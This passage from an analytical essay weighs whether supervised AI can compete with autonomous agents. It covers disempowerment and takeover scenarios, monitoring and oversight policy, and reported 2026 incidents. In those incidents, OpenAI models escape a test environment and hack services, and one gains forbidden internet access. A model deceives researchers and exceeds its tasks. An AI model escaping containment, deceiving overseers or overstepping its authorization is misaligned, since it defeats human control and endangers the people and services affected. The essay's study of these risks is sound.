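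He also describes two countries that use AI to detect attacks and have promised to retaliate with everything they have. In one version, the system launches the weapons itself. In the other, people give the order, but they have public instructions to do so whenever the system reports an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions. A person in the loop adds little protection if competition or deterrence already determines what they must do.

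These stories are not forecasts, and Christiano thought they left out the most important step, which is how shareholders end up with nothing when every machine is supposed to be working for them. A company whose AI really served its shareholders, he argued, would also automate, trade and produce as fast as it could, and would then give them what it earned. If food or oxygen became scarce, its AI would work as hard to secure them for the shareholders as it had to build factories.

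Critch imagines an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board to make sure it is doing what they want. The board finds the meetings slow and bureaucratic, and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because other boards are doing the same. All the boards would prefer that everyone slowed down, but they fail to agree to do so.

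This is the clearest account of how obedience could lead to the loss of supervision. Critch thinks small errors would then add up. Even if each decision had a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, a million decisions in a row would almost certainly include some that weren't.

Christiano replied that such an AI was misaligned. He considered an AI that drifts from what its owner wants unless they meet every day a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. One reader suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work the meetings would take. If a small team could keep the AI on course with a few days' work, the AI was nearly aligned to begin with, and the problem would be competitive pressure to skip that work. If the meetings took as much human effort as training the AI had, the problem would be the AI itself.

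Christiano is right that better alignment would make the meetings less necessary. But his reply excludes by definition the case that matters most to a careful owner, in which the AI is good enough to be profitable but not yet good enough to run unsupervised. Most of the agents that companies used in 2025 and 2026 were like this.

### How large the disadvantage would be

Christiano also thought the cost of looking after human interests was too small for competition to matter much. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of its income, while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that the second owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to the amount reinvested, the share would fall by only about 31%.) He added that taxes normally transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people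 who save little.

The same calculation works for supervision. If supervision reduces an owner's continuous growth rate by a fraction c, then by the time its rivals have grown by a factor of G, its size relative to theirs will have changed by a factor of

G^(−c)

For 10,000-fold growth, this gives the following results.

| Reduction in the owner's growth rate | Final size relative to rivals of the same initial size |
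|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 1% |

An owner can therefore sustain Christiano's 1% budget for oversight almost indefinitely, provided it reduces growth by no more than 1%. If an owner grows half as fast because its AI keeps waiting for people, its share will shrink to almost nothing. How long this takes depends on how fast the economy grows. Growing 10,000-fold takes more than 300 years at 3% a year, but a little over 13 years if the economy doubles every year. Since people don't speed up when their AI does, an owner that keeps the same checks may move from the top row of the table to the bottom row as its AI gets faster.

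Critch expected the advantage of ignoring human values to be larger early on, while AI was still spreading through the economy. He also thought the easiest way for careful owners to gain influence would often be to copy careless owners or invest in them. This is plausible, because someone who owns part of a careful company can avoid losing money by buying shares in its reckless competitor, although their money then funds the practice they were trying to avoid.

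Critch was less convincing about why the production-minded parts of rival societies would work together against everyone else. Christiano gave the example of American and Chinese widget makers. An American company that gave its best ideas to Chinese competitors would make less money than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate the company that gave them away. Critch replied that two companies might agree to charge each other less if it benefited both. But ordinary companies already do that, and such agreements don't explain why their owners would lose control.

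Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about advanced AI, doubted the story for a different reason. He argued that the United States, its allies and China made up a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI industry, so they could sacrifice a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. If their AI advisers were honest, they would also learn of an approaching disaster in time to act. He accepted that this would change if AI allowed small companies or countries to match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Critch still thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3%.

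Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, suggested that owners with obedient AI could have it work out how the owners should cooperate. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* gives reasons to doubt that AI will be unusually good at this. People can often guess one another's aims because they have similar backgrounds, whereas AIs may have unfamiliar goals and be willing to bet everything on an even chance of doubling it. Letting AIs inspect one another's workings might not help, because a developer could hide a trigger that completely changed an AI's behavior. If some AIs do learn to cooperate well, they may do so at the expense of people they leave out.

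### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and would have less reason if most of its revenue came from a few AI companies. As AI replaces people in more roles, people lose influence over these institutions, even if no AI rebels. Losing influence in one area makes losses in the others harder to resist. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can still lobby the government those workers vote for.

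Human approval is a small part of companies' dependence on people. As long as a company needs a clerk's signature to release a payment, the clerk can refuse to sign. If the company removes that step to keep up with a competitor, it saves a few minutes, but the clerk loses a way to stop a fraud. The company may not notice any harm, in which case it won't count this loss when it decides whether checking is worth the time.

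Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, doubted that this would happen if developers could align each AI with the intentions of the people it worked for at little extra cost. His objection resembles Christiano's reply to Critch. People with loyal and very capable AI could ask it whether they were losing control, and it could help them prevent that. Kulveit answered that organizations, not individuals, develop and use most AI. Many organizations serve people less well than they appear to, so AI perfectly loyal to an organization could still leave people with little power.

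Greenblatt's point is reassuring for anyone who owns a share of the AI and can give it instructions, but less so for someone whose only influence came from a job. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore says more about what happens to people who own no AI than about whether owners who delegate more displace owners who supervise.

### Obedient AI and aggressive owners

Seth Herd had argued that developers would and probably should build AI that follows instructions. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he worried that, unless someone prevented it, more and more people would then control AI that obeyed them and could improve itself. Whoever attacks first may well win, because they can hide while their AI becomes more powerful, then strike before the others are ready. Even owners who would prefer peace then have a reason to attack first.

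The chance of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If ten owners each have a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance that at least one attacks within ten years is 63%. With 100 owners, it is more than 99.9%. Even if each of the 100 were ten times less likely to attack, the chance would still be 63%. One aggressive owner could be enough to start a war, even if the typical owner is cautious.

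In later discussions, Herd said that people would probably succeed in aligning AI but might well destroy themselves afterward through paranoia, aggression or foolishness. He concluded that politics would decide the matter, which he said he hated because he had no expertise in politics.

Herd's scenario doesn't support the original claim that AI under human control can't compete. The winner's AI does what it is told, and the winner may have supervised every important step of the attack. Cheaper or faster supervision wouldn't help the victims. The scenario raises a different objection, about who controls obedient AI and how many people do.

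Critch's example of an automated chief executive supports Gwern and Dai's view much more. An obedient AI can compete, but its owner may have to stop checking it to stay in business. The danger they predicted then returns because the owner has told the AI to act without approval. How soon that happens depends on how much the checks slow the owner's growth and how much damage they prevent. A careful owner can keep oversight for a very long time without help if it slows growth by 1%, but will probably need rules that also bind its rivals if it slows growth by 20%.

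## Whether competition can be restrained

If every owner has to make the same checks, no owner falls behind by making them. AI that depends on its overseers therefore doesn't have to outcompete unrestrained agents, provided laws, lawsuits or the cost of accidents also hold back its rivals. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the spread of agents, but he thought the economic pressure would remain.

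### Proposals to stop short of full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as they give an AI more control. They worked at Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. They divide systems into five levels of autonomy, which the invoice assistant can illustrate.

| Level | What the AI model controls | Invoice example |
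|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarizes an invoice |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Marks an invoice "pay" or "query" |
| Tool call | Which function the program runs, and with what inputs | Looks up the matching order |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Clears the backlog with the functions it has |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program for paying suppliers |

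Mitchell and colleagues want developers to avoid only the last level, systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Their proposal would allow an assistant that clears the whole backlog without asking anyone, so it would permit many of the agents that Gwern and Dai expected to beat supervised ones. It might rule out some coding agents, depending on whether confining an agent to one folder counts as such a limit.

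Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human control of a decision that could kill millions and leaves a few minutes for checking, but a weaker one for human control of frequent, easily reversed decisions.

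Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. But by their own analysis, an accurate system saves people more time as it becomes more autonomous, and Gwern expected owners to pay for that. Mitchell and colleagues answer people who think full autonomy would help explain human intelligence or solve global problems, but not people who think rivals will build fully autonomous agents anyway. They do call for policies that preserve human control, and those policies could bind rivals if governments enforced them.

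In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building an AI that isn't an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observed and answer questions about them, with an estimate of its uncertainty. Researchers could use it to make faster progress, including on AI safety.

Bengio and colleagues accept that someone may build agents despite the risks, and suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It could estimate the chance that an agent's next action would do serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. This would take up little human time if the estimates were good. If it wrongly blocked one harmless action in 1,000, and a person needed 30 seconds to clear each one, an agent that took 5,000 actions in 50 minutes would lose two and a half minutes. But the proposal does more to reduce delays from human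 review than to restrain reckless companies, because the company with the most dangerous agent may also be the least willing to install a guardrail.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Aguirre (2023) wants to prevent the development of AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and to develop AI as a tool instead. On his essay's website, Keep the Future Human, he argues that governments can impose such limits because they have already limited nuclear technology, space weapons and the genetic engineering of humans.

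He also thinks the "inevitable winner" of the race would be AI itself, not any of its participants. A later essay announced on Keep the Future Human argues that superintelligent agents would absorb their owners' power instead of adding to it. If he is right, an owner has a selfish reason not to build such an agent, even if a rival might.

However, this applies only to agents powerful enough to escape control. Today's coding agents are useful to their owners, and a slightly better one will probably be more useful still, so a company could reach the dangerous kind through a series of profitable steps. Nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent. Only a few countries have them, but international limits did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands. Governments could monitor the large data centers that developers need to train the most capable AI, but a finished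 model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

### Making owners pay for mistakes

Aguirre's proposals include strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Even careful developers would have to pay for any harm these systems caused.

Liability can make human checks worth paying for. In the earlier example, a $50 review guarded against a 1% chance of a $10,000 mistake. If the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, each review prevents $80 in losses on average. But if customers and strangers bear nine-tenths of the damage, the review saves the company only $8, so the company will drop it. If the company must pay at least $6,250 of each $10,000 loss, it has a reason to keep the review.

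Liability works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it can pay for at most 1% of the damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as wanting regulation in addition to liability. Amodei would hold companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

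Liability also doesn't favor human checks over other kinds. A company that has to pay for its AI's mistakes will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, which may be another AI.

### Accidents and delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company then stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer.

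OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that meeting the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Automatic monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered. Jan Leike had thought that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. An accident made OpenAI willing to accept about twice that, although mainly for training and testing, where no customer could switch to another supplier.

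People join this monitoring only when something looks wrong. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the alert is serious enough, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent that acts every 0.6 seconds could take 6,000 actions in that hour. The monitoring takes far less human time than approving each action, but people may respond too late to prevent harm that takes only minutes.

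In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Training resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI now intends to train these models without any internet access until it has better safeguards.

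OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But in internal tests, the model didn't always follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

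OpenAI's cancellation of a model release is the best evidence from 2026 that greater autonomy doesn't automatically win, but it may also have been a commercial decision. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or telling users what it had done, and customers dislike both faults. On November 17, less than two months after holding that model back, the company released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI advertised better performance on complex work and closer attention to users' directions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These changes weren't meant to make the model ask for approval more often.

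Delays this short set a company back only slightly. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. If one company stops for 11 days while its rival carries on, the rival's AI will be able to complete tasks about 6% longer. After a six-week stop, the difference is about 27%. OpenAI's loss would be smaller because it paused only some of its work. The gap also won't widen after training resumes, unless the rival's lead helps it improve its next model faster.

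OpenAI responded to its accidents mainly with isolation and automatic monitoring, much as traders relied on automatic limits after Knight Capital's losses. The accidents therefore gave it a strong reason to control its agents, but not to have a person approve each action.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's experience supports the critics. In 2023, it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

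Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. These people wanted to be careful, and their view is very close to Gwern's.

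Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

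Under the old policy, Anthropic still introduced its existing safeguards on its own without an unreasonable burden, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement. Companies seem able to adopt safeguards despite competition when the burden is fairly small. The promise to stop could have been a much greater burden, and Anthropic dropped it before anyone could find out whether the company would keep it.

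But Anthropic slowed down nine months later. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It would use the extra six weeks to move staff to safety work and improve security. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the launch delays costly. He said that no particular accident or danger had caused the six-week delay. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, so it had new investors to satisfy.

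Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models. If a company trains a new model every four months, the wait takes up about 11% of the time between models. The loss should be smaller than that, since researchers can use the previous model while they wait. A delay once per model also slows work far less than a delay before every action.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants companies to slow down during the most dangerous period, and thinks careful companies can lead their rivals to copy them by attracting staff and customers. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a leading company can slow down for a few weeks without a law requiring it, but not that it could do so for a year while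 its rivals carried on.

### Approval or the ability to intervene

A law would be harder to drop than a company's promise. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who gets a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it.

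In most cases, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each action. A bank could let its AI decide thousands of loan applications a day if trained staff could monitor the decisions and overrule them. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police work and border control. This rule does require approval of each action, but it covers a very small part of what AI does. Article 14 would not normally apply to the invoice assistant or to a coding agent.

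Companies don't have to comply yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later, but an amendment delayed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). When the rules do apply, they will bind everyone who sells such systems in Europe, so a careful company there won't lose customers to a rival that leaves out the controls. But they won't stop a rival from using faster, unsupervised AI elsewhere.

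The White House accord of September 29 is weaker. Donald Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These measures might reveal that a company supervises its AI badly, but they don't require a person to approve what the AI does. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

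| Measure | Binding? | Must a person approve each action? | Must people be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, most high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Yes |
| Article 14, remote biometric identification | From December 2027 | Yes, two people, with some exceptions | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | Only as far as a company's own controls provide for it |
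| OpenAI's monitoring | Company policy | No | Yes |

Amodei wants legislation to go further. His proposals in November included compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around them. He also writes that the evaluators already working with the companies have not received all the access they were promised. None of Amodei's main proposals would require a person to approve an AI's individual actions.

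Limits on the speed of AI development could still help owners who supervise their AI, because the delay from human checks becomes a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster. If a limit spread a tenfold speed-up over four years instead of two, owners would have longer to adapt, and developers would have longer to teach AI to predict what people would approve of.

Governments could also require human approval only for irreversible actions, which are rare enough in Anthropic's data that approving them would take little time. If the rule applied to every company, none would lose business to a competitor by following it. But regulators would have to decide which actions count as irreversible and make sure people examined the actions they approved. Companies in countries without the rule could still skip approval.
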